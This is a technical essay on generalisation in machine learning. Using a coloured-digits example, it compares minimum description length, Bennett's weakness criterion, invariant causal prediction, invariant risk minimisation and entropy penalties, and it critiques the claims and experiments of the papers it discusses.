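In the version where shape determines the label exactly, a few digits of the wrong colour would make the simple colour rule inconsistent with the data. But a learner that minimises total description length could still use colour and encode the exceptions separately. If 1% of the digits had the wrong colour, encoding the exceptions would take about 0.08 bits per digit. If the program for recognising shape took 10,000 bits, the shape rule would give the shorter total only after about 124,000 digits.

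## How far the answer depends on the description language

The figure of 124,000 digits applies to a description language in which the colour rule takes 2 bits and a program for recognising shape takes 10,000. If the language instead has a library with a digit recogniser that takes 20 bits to call, the shape rule gives the shorter total after only about 220 digits, although the digits and the rules are the same.

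### The invariance theorem

The *invariance theorem* limits how much the language can matter. For two universal programming languages U and V, meaning languages that can express any computation, there is a constant c such that for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c,

where K_U(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x when programs are written in U. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) credits the theorem to Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin, who reached it independently between 1964 and 1966.

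The proof uses an interpreter for V, written in U. Putting it in front of a V program lets that program run in U. The shortest U program for x is therefore at most as long as the shortest V program for x plus the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, so c is the length of the longer interpreter.

The theorem requires languages that can run any program from another language after adding at most a constant number of symbols to it. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) describes a universal machine that reads each program as a row of 1s. A 20-bit program could take about a million symbols on this machine, and no constant limits the increase for all programs.

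### When the constant decides

A learner that compares two hypotheses needs only the difference between their description lengths. Changing the description language can lengthen one by up to c bits and shorten the other by up to c, so the difference can change by up to 2c.

Suppose c is 300 bits. On the pooled digits, colour saves 0.20 bits per label compared with shape, so a change of 2c, or 600 bits, could reverse the choice for any sample of up to about 3,000 digits. With a million digits, colour saves about 201,000 bits, so changing the language cannot reverse the choice.

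More data does not help if a colour rule and a shape rule fit equally well. When every high digit in training is red and every low digit is green, each new digit adds the same number of bits to both rules' total description lengths. The choice between them then depends on the description language, however large the sample.

The constant can also be very large. *LT^2C^2* (2013), which studies the complexity of short sequences, points out that every sequence has minimal complexity on some machine. For example, a language could use the one-bit program 0 to print a particular string of a million random bits, and put a 1 in front of every other program. This would shorten the string's description by about a million bits and lengthen all other descriptions by only one bit. The Kraft inequality limits how many hypotheses can have short descriptions, but it doesn't determine which ones do.

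### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the problem in the 1950s with an invented word, *grue*. An object is grue if it is first examined before a certain time t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. *Bleen* is defined the same way, with green and blue swapped. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue, so the rules "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for every emerald first examined after t.

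Whether a colour word's definition mentions a time depends on which colour words the speaker starts with, so we can't reject grue just because its definition mentions one. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen would define green as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise".

Suppose each language uses one bit to choose a colour word, one bit to indicate whether the word changes at some time and, if it does, 20 bits to give the time.

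| Rule | Language with green and blue | Language with grue and bleen |
|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | 2 bits | 22 bits |
| All emeralds are grue | 22 bits | 2 bits |

Each language describes its own rule in 20 fewer bits than the other rule, so switching languages changes the difference in length by 40 bits. This is twice the translation constant, since translating between the languages requires only the 20 bits that state t.

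The Occam bound also gives no reason to prefer one speaker's rule to the other's. After a sample of 1,000 emeralds drawn from those examined before t, each speaker's 2-bit rule has an error rate of at most 0.44%, with 95% confidence. Neither guarantee applies to emeralds first examined after t.

### Reasonable languages and prior knowledge

Kolmogorov accepted that the choice of language was partly arbitrary. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* reports that in 1965 he thought "reasonable" languages would give complexities that differed by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Differences of that size would matter little when comparing long texts or large data sets. But they could change the choice for 1,000 digits, where colour's advantage over shape is 201 bits, or for emeralds, where 20 bits are enough to change it.

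Vitányi and Li describe the shortest effective description length as "asymptotically unique and objective", but a learner only ever has finite data. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) adds that the invariance theorem gives no information about how fast complexities in different languages converge, and leaves open whether some natural universal machine would do better than the others.

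Grünwald has a different answer to the objection that description length is arbitrary. Later versions of MDL prescribe a code for each model that does not depend on how its parameters are written. For 100 coin tosses, for instance, the normalised maximum likelihood code adds 3.7 bits for the unknown bias, whether the user writes it as a probability or as odds. This removes the arbitrariness within a model, but a learner who compares "green" with "grue" still has to decide which hypothesis gets the shorter code.

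Another defence is that ordinary languages reflect knowledge about the world. People have a word for green and none for grue because, in their experience, green things have not turned blue on a particular date. A library contains a digit recogniser because programmers have found that shapes matter. A short description in such a language is therefore some evidence that a hypothesis will hold in new cases.

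This seems right, but it means that the result depends on the knowledge built into the language. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues present a description language as a way to express a preference among hypotheses, and their bound holds for any prefix code. A learner who can call the recogniser in 20 bits benefits from the examples that someone else used to build it, much as lifted description length leaves out the information needed to know what to ignore. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) discusses whether the theory of program length can justify preferring simple hypotheses at all, and treats the question as unsettled.

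### Weakness

Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, argues that a learner should ignore length, because it depends on how a hypothesis is written and generalisation depends on what the hypothesis permits. He proposes choosing the *weakest* hypothesis that fits, meaning the one that rules out least.

His definitions start with a set of possible states of the world. A *vocabulary* is a finite set of terms, each true or false in every state. A *statement* is a set of terms that can all be true together. The *extension* of a statement is the set of all statements that contain it, including itself, and the statement's *weakness* is the number of statements in that set.

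For the digits, the vocabulary could be red, green, high and low. There are nine statements: the empty one, the four single terms, and the four combinations of a colour with a shape. The extension of {red} consists of {red}, {red, high} and {red, low}, so {red} has a weakness of 3. The statement {red, high} has a weakness of 1, and the empty statement, which rules out nothing, has a weakness of 9.

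Bennett measures description length by the number of terms in a statement. Removing a term makes a statement both shorter and weaker, so a preference for shorter statements can conflict with a preference for weaker ones only when neither of the two statements being compared contains all of the other's terms.

### A shorter hypothesis that permits less

Bennett gives an example with eleven terms and six statements. The learner receives a partial statement, called a situation, and must complete it correctly. The situations are {a, b} and {e, b}. A hypothesis fits the task if it permits exactly the correct completions.

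| Statement | Completes a situation | Correct | Contains z | Contains j and k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c, d, j, k, z} | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| {e, b, c, d, k} | Yes | No | No | No |
| {e, b, g, d, j, k, z} | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| {a, f, c, d, j} | No | – | No | No |
| {a, f, c, h, j, k} | No | – | No | Yes |
| {e, f, g, h, j, k} | No | – | No | Yes |

Both {z} and {j, k} fit, because each permits the two correct completions and excludes the wrong one. The hypothesis {z} is shorter, with one term and two extensions, while {j, k} is weaker, with two terms and four extensions.

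These counts hold only for the six statements in the table. By Bennett's definition, every subset of a statement is also a statement, which is the only reason {z} counts as one. If we include all the subsets, {z} has 112 extensions and {j, k} has 77, so the shorter hypothesis is also the weaker one. The two hypotheses would also no longer fit the same task, since {a, b, z} contains z but neither j nor k.

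The criteria can conflict in other cases. In simulations for *No Selves, No Consciousness* (2026), Bennett generated random vocabularies and all the statements possible in each. The weakest and shortest hypotheses differed on about 31% of tasks.

### Where the proof assumes uniform tasks

Bennett claims that the weakest hypothesis is the most likely to remain correct when the task expands to new situations. His argument runs as follows:

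1. All hypotheses that fit the known task permit the same completions of its situations. They differ only in what they permit elsewhere.
2. A weaker hypothesis therefore permits more statements outside the known task.
3. If there are N outside statements, the larger task could require any of 2^N sets of them. A hypothesis that permits M of the statements permits everything in 2^M of those sets.
4. The probability that the hypothesis generalises is therefore 2^M / 2^N, which is largest for the weakest hypothesis.

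Step 4 converts a count of sets into a probability by assuming that all the sets are equally likely. Bennett states this assumption explicitly, as a uniform distribution over tasks. The six-statement example has three outside statements, which give eight possible sets. The hypothesis {z} permits none of the three, so its probability is 1/8, while {j, k} permits two, so its probability is 4/8.

Bennett defines a hypothesis as generalising if it permits exactly the correct completions, but the count in step 3 also has a problem, because it includes sets for which the hypothesis permits too much. Suppose the larger task covers all six statements. Then {z} is exactly right only if none of the outside statements is correct, and {j, k} only if the last two in the table are correct and {a, f, c, d, j} is not. Each hypothesis therefore has a 1/8 probability of being exactly right. In general, a hypothesis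 that fits the known task is exactly right for only one of the possible sets, so the weakest hypothesis has no advantage by this standard when tasks are uniformly distributed.

The next table varies the probability that each outside statement is correct, independently of the others. Under the lenient standard, a hypothesis succeeds if it permits every correct statement, even if it also permits wrong ones.

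| Probability that each outside statement is correct | {z}, exactly right | {j, k}, exactly right | {z}, lenient | {j, k}, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.729 | 0.009 | 0.729 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.081 | 0.001 | 0.100 |

Weakness is always better by the lenient standard, because permitting more can never make the result worse, but it is better by the exact standard only if most of the outside statements are correct.

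Bennett renames weakness "freedom" in *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom* (2026) and says there that his doctoral thesis "repaired and restated" the result. The version in the 2026 paper explicitly uses the lenient standard and does not penalise extra outputs. Suppose a new input has twelve possible outputs, and a random non-empty set of them will be required. A model that permits six outputs has a 1.5% chance of permitting every required output, while one that permits all twelve always does. But the second model makes no prediction, which log loss or accuracy would penalise.

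The uniform distribution is a strong assumption. It makes the correctness of every outside statement a fair coin flip, so nothing the learner has observed is evidence about new cases. Bennett, however, defends it as the least assumption one can make. His paper *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) says that any other distribution would imply that the environment favours some goals, and his thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines* (2025), calls any alternative an unnecessary assumption.

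*No Selves, No Consciousness* also simulated unequal probabilities, which averaged about 26%. In these simulations, the weakest hypothesis was the best available choice about 92% of the time, and the shortest about 70%. This suggests that the weakest hypothesis can keep its advantage without uniform probabilities, but the simulations scored hypotheses on compatibility with future constraints, which favours permissive ones.

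### Binary arithmetic

In the 2023 paper, Bennett also compared the two criteria on binary addition and multiplication. Each case was an 8-bit string of four input bits followed by four output bits. For example, if the input represents two 2-bit numbers, 10110101 records that 2 + 3 = 5. There are 16 possible inputs, so there are 16 correct strings for each operation.

In each trial, a program took some of the correct strings and found the weakest and the shortest logical formulas that fitted them. It then removed the same bit from all 16 strings and used each formula to restore it. A formula generalised if the result was exactly the 16 correct strings. The table gives the share of trials in which each formula generalised, with 95% intervals.

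| Operation | Examples | Weakest | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% ± 3.9 | 10% ± 3.7 |
| Addition | 10 | 27% ± 6.4 | 13% ± 4.8 |
| Addition | 14 | 68% ± 10.6 | 24% ± 9.7 |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% ± 2.6 | 1% ± 1.1 |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% ± 4.5 | 8% ± 3.4 |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% ± 6.1 | 21% ± 5.0 |

The weakest formula did better in every row, and the difference is clear with 10 or 14 examples. With six, the intervals overlap for addition and are barely separate for multiplication. The multiplication rates correspond to roughly 12 and 2 successes in 256 trials, too few to give a reliable ratio. The differences are smaller if we count partial success. With 14 examples of addition, the weakest formulas recovered 98% of the correct strings on average, and the shortest recovered 91%.

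The 2023 paper and the thesis correctly report that the weakest formulas generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the shortest, or 110% to 500% of that rate. This is an improvement of 10% to 400%, and the upper figure comes from the row with about 12 successes for the weakest formulas and 2 for the shortest. Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, mistakenly calls it a "110 - 500% improvement", and *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom* makes the same mistake in saying that weakness beat MDL "by 110-500%".

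The test used the exact standard, so the proof does not explain the results. If the learner could have used any formula, the weakest fitting formula would have permitted both values of the missing bit for every unfamiliar string, and the learner would have failed every addition trial. The program must therefore have restricted the available formulas, and its success depended partly on how well that restriction suited arithmetic.

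### The cost of the data

Bennett's description length counts only the hypothesis. A two-part code would also count the bits needed to encode the data, and permissive hypotheses usually need more of them. In the six-statement example, it takes 1 bit to identify one of the two statements that {z} permits and 2 bits to identify one of the four that {j, k} permits. Over 20 observations, the data would take 20 more bits under {j, k} than under {z}. If the receiver already knows the situations, neither hypothesis needs any bits for the data, and {z} still gives the shorter total.

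MDL therefore selects {z} here whether or not the data's code length is included. Leaving it out matters more when the data are noisy. In the pooled digits, each of the four inputs appears sometimes with label 1 and sometimes with label 0. A hypothesis that must permit everything observed will eventually have to permit both labels for every input, so weakness cannot rank the four abstractions.

Preferring the weakest rule does not find the invariant in the noise-free version either. When every high digit in training is red and every low digit is green, "1 if red" and "1 if high" each permit one label per input, so they permit the same number of cases and are equally weak. If the vocabulary can express it, a still weaker rule also fits the training data. It labels red high digits 1 and green low digits 0, and permits either label for green high digits and red low digits. This rule avoids the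 shortcut but gives no prediction for a green 7.

### Weakness also depends on the vocabulary

In *No Selves, No Consciousness*, Bennett says that weakness does not depend on the choice of encoding. This is true in the limited sense that, if the vocabulary of outputs is fixed, rewriting a network's weights without changing its outputs leaves its weakness unchanged. The length of the shortest program for a function also does not depend on how the function is written.

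Changing the vocabulary can reverse the choice. Suppose the terms are "green after t", "blue after t" and three mutually exclusive shades of green, each compatible only with "green after t". The hypothesis "green after t" then has four extensions (itself alone and itself with each shade), while "blue after t" has only itself. If the vocabulary instead had three shades of blue and none of green, "blue after t" would be the weaker hypothesis, and choosing the weakest hypothesis would mean choosing grue.

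Even within one vocabulary, hypotheses with the same meaning can differ in weakness. Suppose the terms are j, k and m, where m is true exactly when j and k both are. The hypothesis {j, k} has two extensions, {j, k} and {j, k, m}, while {m} has four, because j and k can each be included or left out. Counting the states in which a hypothesis is true would give both the same weakness, and could also restore the counts of 2 and 4 in Bennett's example. The result would then depend on how finely the states divide up the world.

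*Why the Third Axis Is Freedom* acknowledges that the numerical value of freedom depends on the language, and recommends fixing the language before comparing values. In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett uses the choice of vocabulary to explain why short hypotheses often generalise. If every set of states had its own term, any hypothesis could be one term long and length would be uninformative. Real vocabularies are finite, and he argues that designers and natural selection favour those in which weak statements are short. As with the defence of ordinary languages, the success of short descriptions would then come from how people or evolution built the language.

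### Experiments with neural networks

*Why the Third Axis Is Freedom* tests weakness on generative networks trained with Explorative Modeling, in which a network produces K candidate outputs for each training example and learns only from the closest one. A few of the twelve possible outputs were much more common than the others during training, but all twelve were equally likely in the new test cases.

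For each of 30 simulated worlds, Bennett trained 48 candidate networks and compared two ways of choosing one. The standard method chose the network that did best on validation data resembling the training data. The second method considered only networks within 3% of the best validation score and favoured those that produced a wider range of outputs. The test score was the probability that at least one of eight attempts was correct. The second method did better in 29 of the 30 worlds, with an average score of 0.389 compared with 0.317 for the standard method. Its average score on data like the training set was slightly lower, at 0.765 compared with 0.787.

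The comparison favoured weakness in several ways. A network that gets eight attempts at twelve equally likely outputs benefits from variety. The freedom-based method could also use 256 unlabelled inputs from the test setting, which the standard method could not, and Bennett had calibrated it on 24 other simulated worlds. The networks chosen by the freedom-based method usually had a larger K. When Bennett compared only networks with the same K and the same amount of training, the method still did better in all 30 worlds, but by only 0.006 on average. The standard method was validation accuracy, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether weakness is better than minimum description length.

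The paper also includes a case in which the weaker model does worse. There are three equally likely outputs, and each model gets two attempts. A model that gives two of the outputs a probability of 0.5 each succeeds half the time. A model that gives the three outputs probabilities of 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001 is weaker because it permits all three, but it succeeds only 33% of the time. Weakness depends only on which outputs a model permits, not on the probabilities it gives them.

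Bennett compared weakness with simplicity more directly in *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?*, also from 2026, using 100 networks with the same architecture and training. Weakness had a rank correlation with generalisation of 0.37 on MNIST and 0.38 on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. These correlations are moderate and leave most of the variation between networks unexplained. Simplicity did not predict generalisation on MNIST but had some predictive value on Fashion-MNIST.

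All of these experiments are Bennett's own, and nobody appears to have independently replicated them or published a detailed criticism. He recommends that a replication of the 30-world comparison use separate samples for choosing and scoring the networks, and fix K and the amount of training in advance.

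## Testing for invariance across environments

When every high digit in training is red and every low digit is green, neither the shortest rule nor the weakest one singles out shape. In the original coloured digits, however, colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. This difference is a further clue, but a learner can use it only if it knows which environment each digit came from.

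### The extra requirement

An abstraction T is invariant if, given T, the environment E provides no further information about the target:

I(Y;E | T) = H(Y | T) − H(Y | T, E) = 0.

The first entropy is the log loss of the best single forecaster used in every environment. The second is the average log loss of forecasters fitted to each environment separately. For the two training environments, the difference is 0.014 bits for colour, 0.012 bits for the pair of shape and colour, and zero for both shape alone and the constant, so these last two pass the test.

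Of the fifteen ways of sorting the inputs, the only one besides shape that passes is sorting digits by whether their shape and colour agree. This gives no information about the label, because label 1 has probability one half in both cells. A learner who keeps the most informative abstraction that passes will therefore choose shape, which gives 0.189 bits of information about the label.

The violations are small, so a learner needs a fair amount of data to detect them. With 100 digits from each environment, the gap between 90% and 80% is only about twice its standard error. In a smaller sample, colour will often pass the test too, and the learner will then choose it because it is more informative than shape.

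### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use invariance to look for causes. They start from the premise that a target's direct causes predict it in the same way in every environment, as long as nothing interferes with the target itself. An experimenter can change the causes or the target's effects without changing the probability of the target given its causes.

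Their method has two steps:

1. For every subset of the input features, test whether the target's relation to the subset is the same in all environments.
2. Return only the features that belong to every subset that passed.

For a numerical target, one version of the test fits a linear regression to the pooled data, then checks whether the errors have the same mean and variance in each environment. In data from gene-knockout experiments, for example, one gene's activity varied more when researchers had disabled other genes than when they had not. The empty subset therefore failed. Once Peters and colleagues accounted for a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant, so the subset containing that gene passed.

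If each test wrongly rejects an invariant subset with probability at most α, the method returns only direct causes with probability at least 1 − α. This is because the full set of direct causes is invariant, so it passes with probability at least 1 − α. When it passes, no feature outside it can belong to every subset that passed.

The method may still miss some or all of the causes. For the digits, the empty subset and shape both pass, and they have no feature in common, so the method returns nothing. The empty subset passes because the two labels are equally common in both environments. If 80% of the digits in the second environment were high, label 1 would have a probability of 0.65 there instead of 0.5. The empty subset would then fail, only shape would pass, and the method would return shape.

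With a small sample, this method errs on the side of selecting too few features. If colour passes the invariance test by mistake, more subsets are accepted, and the set of features they all share can shrink but never expand. A learner that keeps only the most informative accepted subset would choose colour because of the same mistake.

Peters and colleagues also give conditions under which the method can find every direct cause with enough data. In linear models with normally distributed noise, it can do so if, for each feature, there is an environment where an intervention on that feature alone changed its mean or variance. In some causal structures, a single intervention on the right feature is enough.

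The result also depends on how the data are divided into environments. Splitting one data set at random gives parts with the same distribution, so every subset of predictors is invariant. Splitting by an effect of the target can make the true causes fail the test. Dividing the pooled digits by colour, for example, would give a high digit label 1 with probability 0.944 in the red group and 0.346 in the green group, so shape would no longer pass.

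The number of subsets to test doubles with each additional feature. Peters and colleagues suggest first discarding features that do not help to predict the target in the pooled data. This does not solve the problem for images, because the features are pixels and, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, causal relations presumably hold between the objects in the picture instead.

### Invariant risk minimisation

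*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, trains a network to find the abstraction. The network has two parts, an abstraction Φ and a predictor w that reads its output. If Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, IRM minimises

Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), subject to w minimising Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) in every training environment e.

The constraint makes the objective hard to optimise, because testing a candidate Φ requires finding the best predictor for each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, treats Φ as the whole predictor and multiplies its output by a dummy number w fixed at 1. It minimises

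Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

The gradient is zero in an environment when making all the outputs slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss there. A network that predicts from colour with 85% confidence is underconfident in the first training environment and overconfident in the second, so its gradients are −0.087 and 0.087, using natural logarithms. A network that predicts from shape with 75% confidence has a gradient of zero in both.

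The forecast from shape scores better than the pooled forecast from colour only when the weight λ exceeds about 19, and better than the pooled forecast from the pair only when λ exceeds about 62.

An invariance requirement can also reject a shortcut that a preference for small weights would favour. Arjovsky and colleagues describe an example in which the target is a million times its cause, and an effect of the target is a million times the target in one environment and ten million times the target in the other. Predicting from the cause requires a weight of 1,000,000, while predicting from the effect requires a weight of at most 0.000001. But the correct weight for the effect differs between the environments, so the invariance requirement rejects it.

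### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Coloured MNIST, the experiment on which the running example is based. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs. The greyscale network had no access to colour.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on pooled data | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training, greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
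| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |

No predictor can be right on more than 85% of new digits drawn from the pool, so the first network must have fitted some noise as well as the colours. IRMv1 removed most of the reliance on colour, but its accuracy was still about four points lower at test than in training. Arjovsky and colleagues found that the IRMv1 network was least invariant for its most extreme outputs, where it had few examples to learn from.

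Two environments were enough here, but the theory asks for many more. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training environments extends to all environments if the training environments are sufficiently varied and number more than

d − r + d/r,

where d is the number of inputs and r is the rank of the abstraction, roughly the number of independent quantities it keeps. With 100 inputs and a rank of 1, this means at least 200 environments. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models such as the network in the experiment.

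### Predictors that escape the penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether a predictor that is not invariant could have both a low loss and a low penalty in IRMv1. A variant of the digits example shows that it can. Suppose that the digit's shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, that labels are −1 and 1, and that training minimises squared error. The best predictor from shape alone outputs 0.8 or −0.8 and has an average squared error of 0.36 in every environment.

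Suppose a predictor always follows the shape, but its output has size 0.956 when the colour agrees and 0.294 when it does not. The penalty's gradient term is zero in both training environments. In the first, the outputs are slightly too small when shape and colour agree and too large when they disagree, and these errors cancel. In the second, the errors are reversed and cancel again. The penalty does not detect them because it measures only whether multiplying all the outputs by the same number would reduce the loss.

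This predictor's squared error is 0.24 in the first environment and 0.30 in the second, so IRMv1 selects it over the shape predictor. When colour predicts the label correctly only 10% of the time, the predictor's error rises to 0.76. The label it considers most likely is still the one the shape indicates, so zero-one accuracy would not reveal the problem.

Kamath and colleagues tried several network designs and losses on Coloured MNIST, and also reversed the roles of the features so that colour was the invariant. IRMv1's failures were more visible in the reversed version. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes another coloured version of MNIST, with two colours for each label. IRM did no better than ordinary training, whether the data had four environments with fixed colours or two with different colour ratios, while a greyscale network worked perfectly.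 IRM's result would be expected if the two labels never shared a colour, because colour would then identify the label perfectly in every training environment and would itself be invariant.

By 2021, critics including Rosenfeld, Kamath, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had raised other objections, which Ahuja and colleagues summarise as failures of the penalty in nonlinear models and problems with tuning it. Tuning is a serious problem for the digits. If a learner chooses λ by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, it will favour a small λ, because using colour raises that accuracy. Choosing λ on data from the test environment avoids this, but then that environment is no longer new to the learner.

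### When the shortcut adds no information

In Coloured MNIST, colour provides information about the label that shape does not. Ahuja and colleagues call shape *partially informative* here, and *fully informative* when colour adds no information about the label once shape is known. Invariance works differently in the two cases.

Suppose shape determines the label exactly, and colour matches the shape 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. Colour alone still fails the invariance requirement. But shape and colour together now pass, because a high digit has label 1 in both environments, whatever its colour. The invariance requirement is therefore no reason to drop colour.

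Keeping colour may seem harmless if shape settles the answer, but a network can combine the two in a way that breaks down later. Suppose shape and colour both take the values −1 and 1, and a classifier guesses label 1 when

w₁ · shape + w₂ · colour

is positive. Every classifier in which w₁ is larger than the absolute value of w₂ is right on all four combinations, so all of them have perfect accuracy in every training environment. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, a high digit with colour −1 has a score of 0.5, which is correctly positive. If a new environment contains a much stronger colour with the value −10, the score becomes −4 and the guess is wrong. More training environments with the original two colours would not help.

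### Adding an entropy penalty

Ahuja and colleagues solve this problem by adding a form of the information bottleneck. Among the predictors that are accurate enough and satisfy the invariance constraint, they choose the one whose output has the lowest entropy. If colour matches shape 90% of the time, an output that depends on both features takes four values and has an entropy of 1.47 bits. An output that depends only on shape takes two values and has an entropy of 1 bit. An output that depends only on colour also has an entropy of 1 bit but makes mistakes, so the method selects shape.

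Minimal sufficiency removes a redundant shortcut for the same reason. But compression cannot replace the invariance constraint, because the bottleneck still selects colour over shape in the original example.

A third feature shows why a learner may need both invariance and the entropy penalty. Suppose that shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, as in the running example, and that ink colour depends on the label as before. The paper is also coloured, and its colour depends only on the shape, matching it 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. Invariance rules out ink colour but allows shape and paper colour together, because paper colour adds no information about the label once shape is known. The entropy penalty then removes paper colour, since shape and paper colour together have an entropy of 1.61 bits on the pooled data and shape alone has 1 bit.

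In practice, Ahuja and colleagues use the variance of the output in place of its entropy, and minimise

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² + γ Var(Φ) ].

The normal distribution has the highest entropy of any continuous distribution with the same variance, so reducing the variance lowers an upper limit on the entropy. Reducing variance is still a loose substitute for reducing entropy. If a classifier has two possible outputs, halving both values reduces the variance by three-quarters, but the output still takes one bit to encode.

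The penalty can also speed up learning. In the example with two binary features, ordinary gradient descent eventually stops using colour, but very slowly. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, in one setting where colour matches shape 90% of the time on average, the variance penalty reduces the ratio of the colour weight to the shape weight to 0.001 while the ratio under ordinary training is still at least 0.09.

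### What the new environments may change

The guarantees depend on how far new environments can differ from the training ones. For linear classification with fully informative features, Ahuja and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee success if the invariant features can take entirely new values. When the two classes are well separated in training, many straight boundaries divide them perfectly. A new environment can contain cases that these boundaries classify differently, and the training data do not determine which is right.

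If the invariant features stay within the values seen in training, the outcome depends on the shortcut:

- If all combinations of invariant and shortcut features in new environments also occurred in training, ordinary training and IRM both succeed, even if they use the shortcut.
- If the shortcut can take new values, ordinary training and IRM both fail.
- With the entropy penalty, a learner succeeds even if the shortcut takes new values, provided that in training the shortcut was a linear function of the invariant features plus independent noise.

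The entropy penalty works in the third case because the noise makes any output that uses the shortcut more variable. These results also assume that the features are bounded, that a gap separates the two classes, and that any label noise has the same rate everywhere.

Linear regression is easier, because a line fitted to one range of values also determines the predictions outside that range. With partially informative features and more than 2d sufficiently varied environments, IRM succeeds with or without the entropy penalty, even if the features take new values. Ordinary training fails even with the entropy penalty.

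### Results with both penalties

The next table gives each method's test accuracy in experiments by Ahuja and colleagues. Shape is fully informative in the second version of Coloured MNIST, and they assume the same about two sets of images labelled by people, Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs) and COCO (pictures of everyday objects).

| Data | Ordinary training | Entropy penalty | IRM | Both penalties |
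|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, original | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Coloured MNIST, shape fully informative | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Terra Incognita | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

The results on both versions of Coloured MNIST fit the theory well. On the original, the entropy penalty alone raises accuracy only to about 50%, the same as guessing. On the version where shape is fully informative, IRM is barely better than ordinary training, and the entropy penalty provides almost all of the improvement.

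Combining the penalties worked less well on the photographs, where the entropy penalty alone did better. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that better tuning would help. In a simulated task with cows, camels and backgrounds, the combined method made no errors with three training environments, but with six its error rate was 43%, compared with 2% for the entropy penalty alone. In theory the combined method should succeed in both cases, so minimising the practical objective does not reliably produce the solution that the theorem describes.

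### Description length over several environments

With data from several environments, minimum description length might find the invariant without an added entropy penalty. Shape needs only one set of probabilities for all the environments, while shape and colour together need a new set whenever the reliability of colour changes.

The running example shows that this saving can be too small. Suppose the receiver knows which environment each digit came from, and there are n digits from each of the two training environments. A code based on shape shares its two probabilities between the environments, so its expected length is about

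1.623n + log₂(2n) bits.

A code that fits the pair separately in each environment has eight probabilities, and its expected length is about

0.998n + 4 log₂ n bits.

The second code is shorter once each environment has about 19 digits. As before, the parameter costs are only rough for samples this small.

| Code | 30 digits per environment | 100 per environment | 1,000 per environment |
|---|---|---|---|
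| Shape, shared | 54.6 | 169.9 | 1,634 |
| Colour, shared | 42.5 | 129.6 | 1,231 |
| Pair, shared | 42.5 | 117.6 | 1,045 |
| Pair, fitted separately | 49.6 | 126.4 | 1,038 |

Shape gives the longest description in every column. With enough data, MDL selects a description that encodes the change in colour's reliability but still uses colour.

Adding environments can increase the pair's lead over shape. Each new environment of n digits adds 2 log₂ n bits for the pair's four probabilities and saves about 0.31n bits on the labels, if colour is as informative there as in the first two on average. The bits saved exceed the bits added when each environment has more than about 32 digits.

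### When recurring shifts favour the invariant

Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, argue that invariants become the shorter code when environments are diverse enough. A learner that relies on a shortcut must add a correction, or *patch*, each time the shortcut changes, and eventually the patches take more bits than the invariant would have. They propose that this explains why brains and artificial networks often develop similar representations.

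If the shortcut model takes L₀ bits, the invariant model L_inv bits, and each patch at least c bits, the invariant is shorter once the number of environments exceeds

E\* = (L_inv − L₀) / c.

Suppose shape and colour each determine the label exactly within every environment, but the label that each colour indicates changes between environments. If the colour rule takes 2 bits, correcting it for each new environment takes 20 bits, and a program for recognising shape takes 10,000 bits, then shape gives the shorter description after about 500 environments.

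This threshold assumes that the patches cannot be compressed together and that the invariant encodes the labels in each environment about as well as the patched shortcut does. Dittrich and Kinne state both assumptions and acknowledge that the threshold comes later if the patches have a common pattern.

The running example breaks the second assumption, because encoding a label takes 0.81 bits in every environment given shape, but only 0.40 or 0.60 given the pair. Some simple shifts also break the first assumption. If colour is right 90% of the time in half of the environments and 10% in the other half, one bit per environment is enough to record whether the colours are reversed. The pair then saves 0.41 bits per digit over shape, so with many environments it gives a shorter total description once each environment has at least three digits. In the version with exact labels, using one-bit patches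 would raise the threshold from 500 environments to about 10,000.

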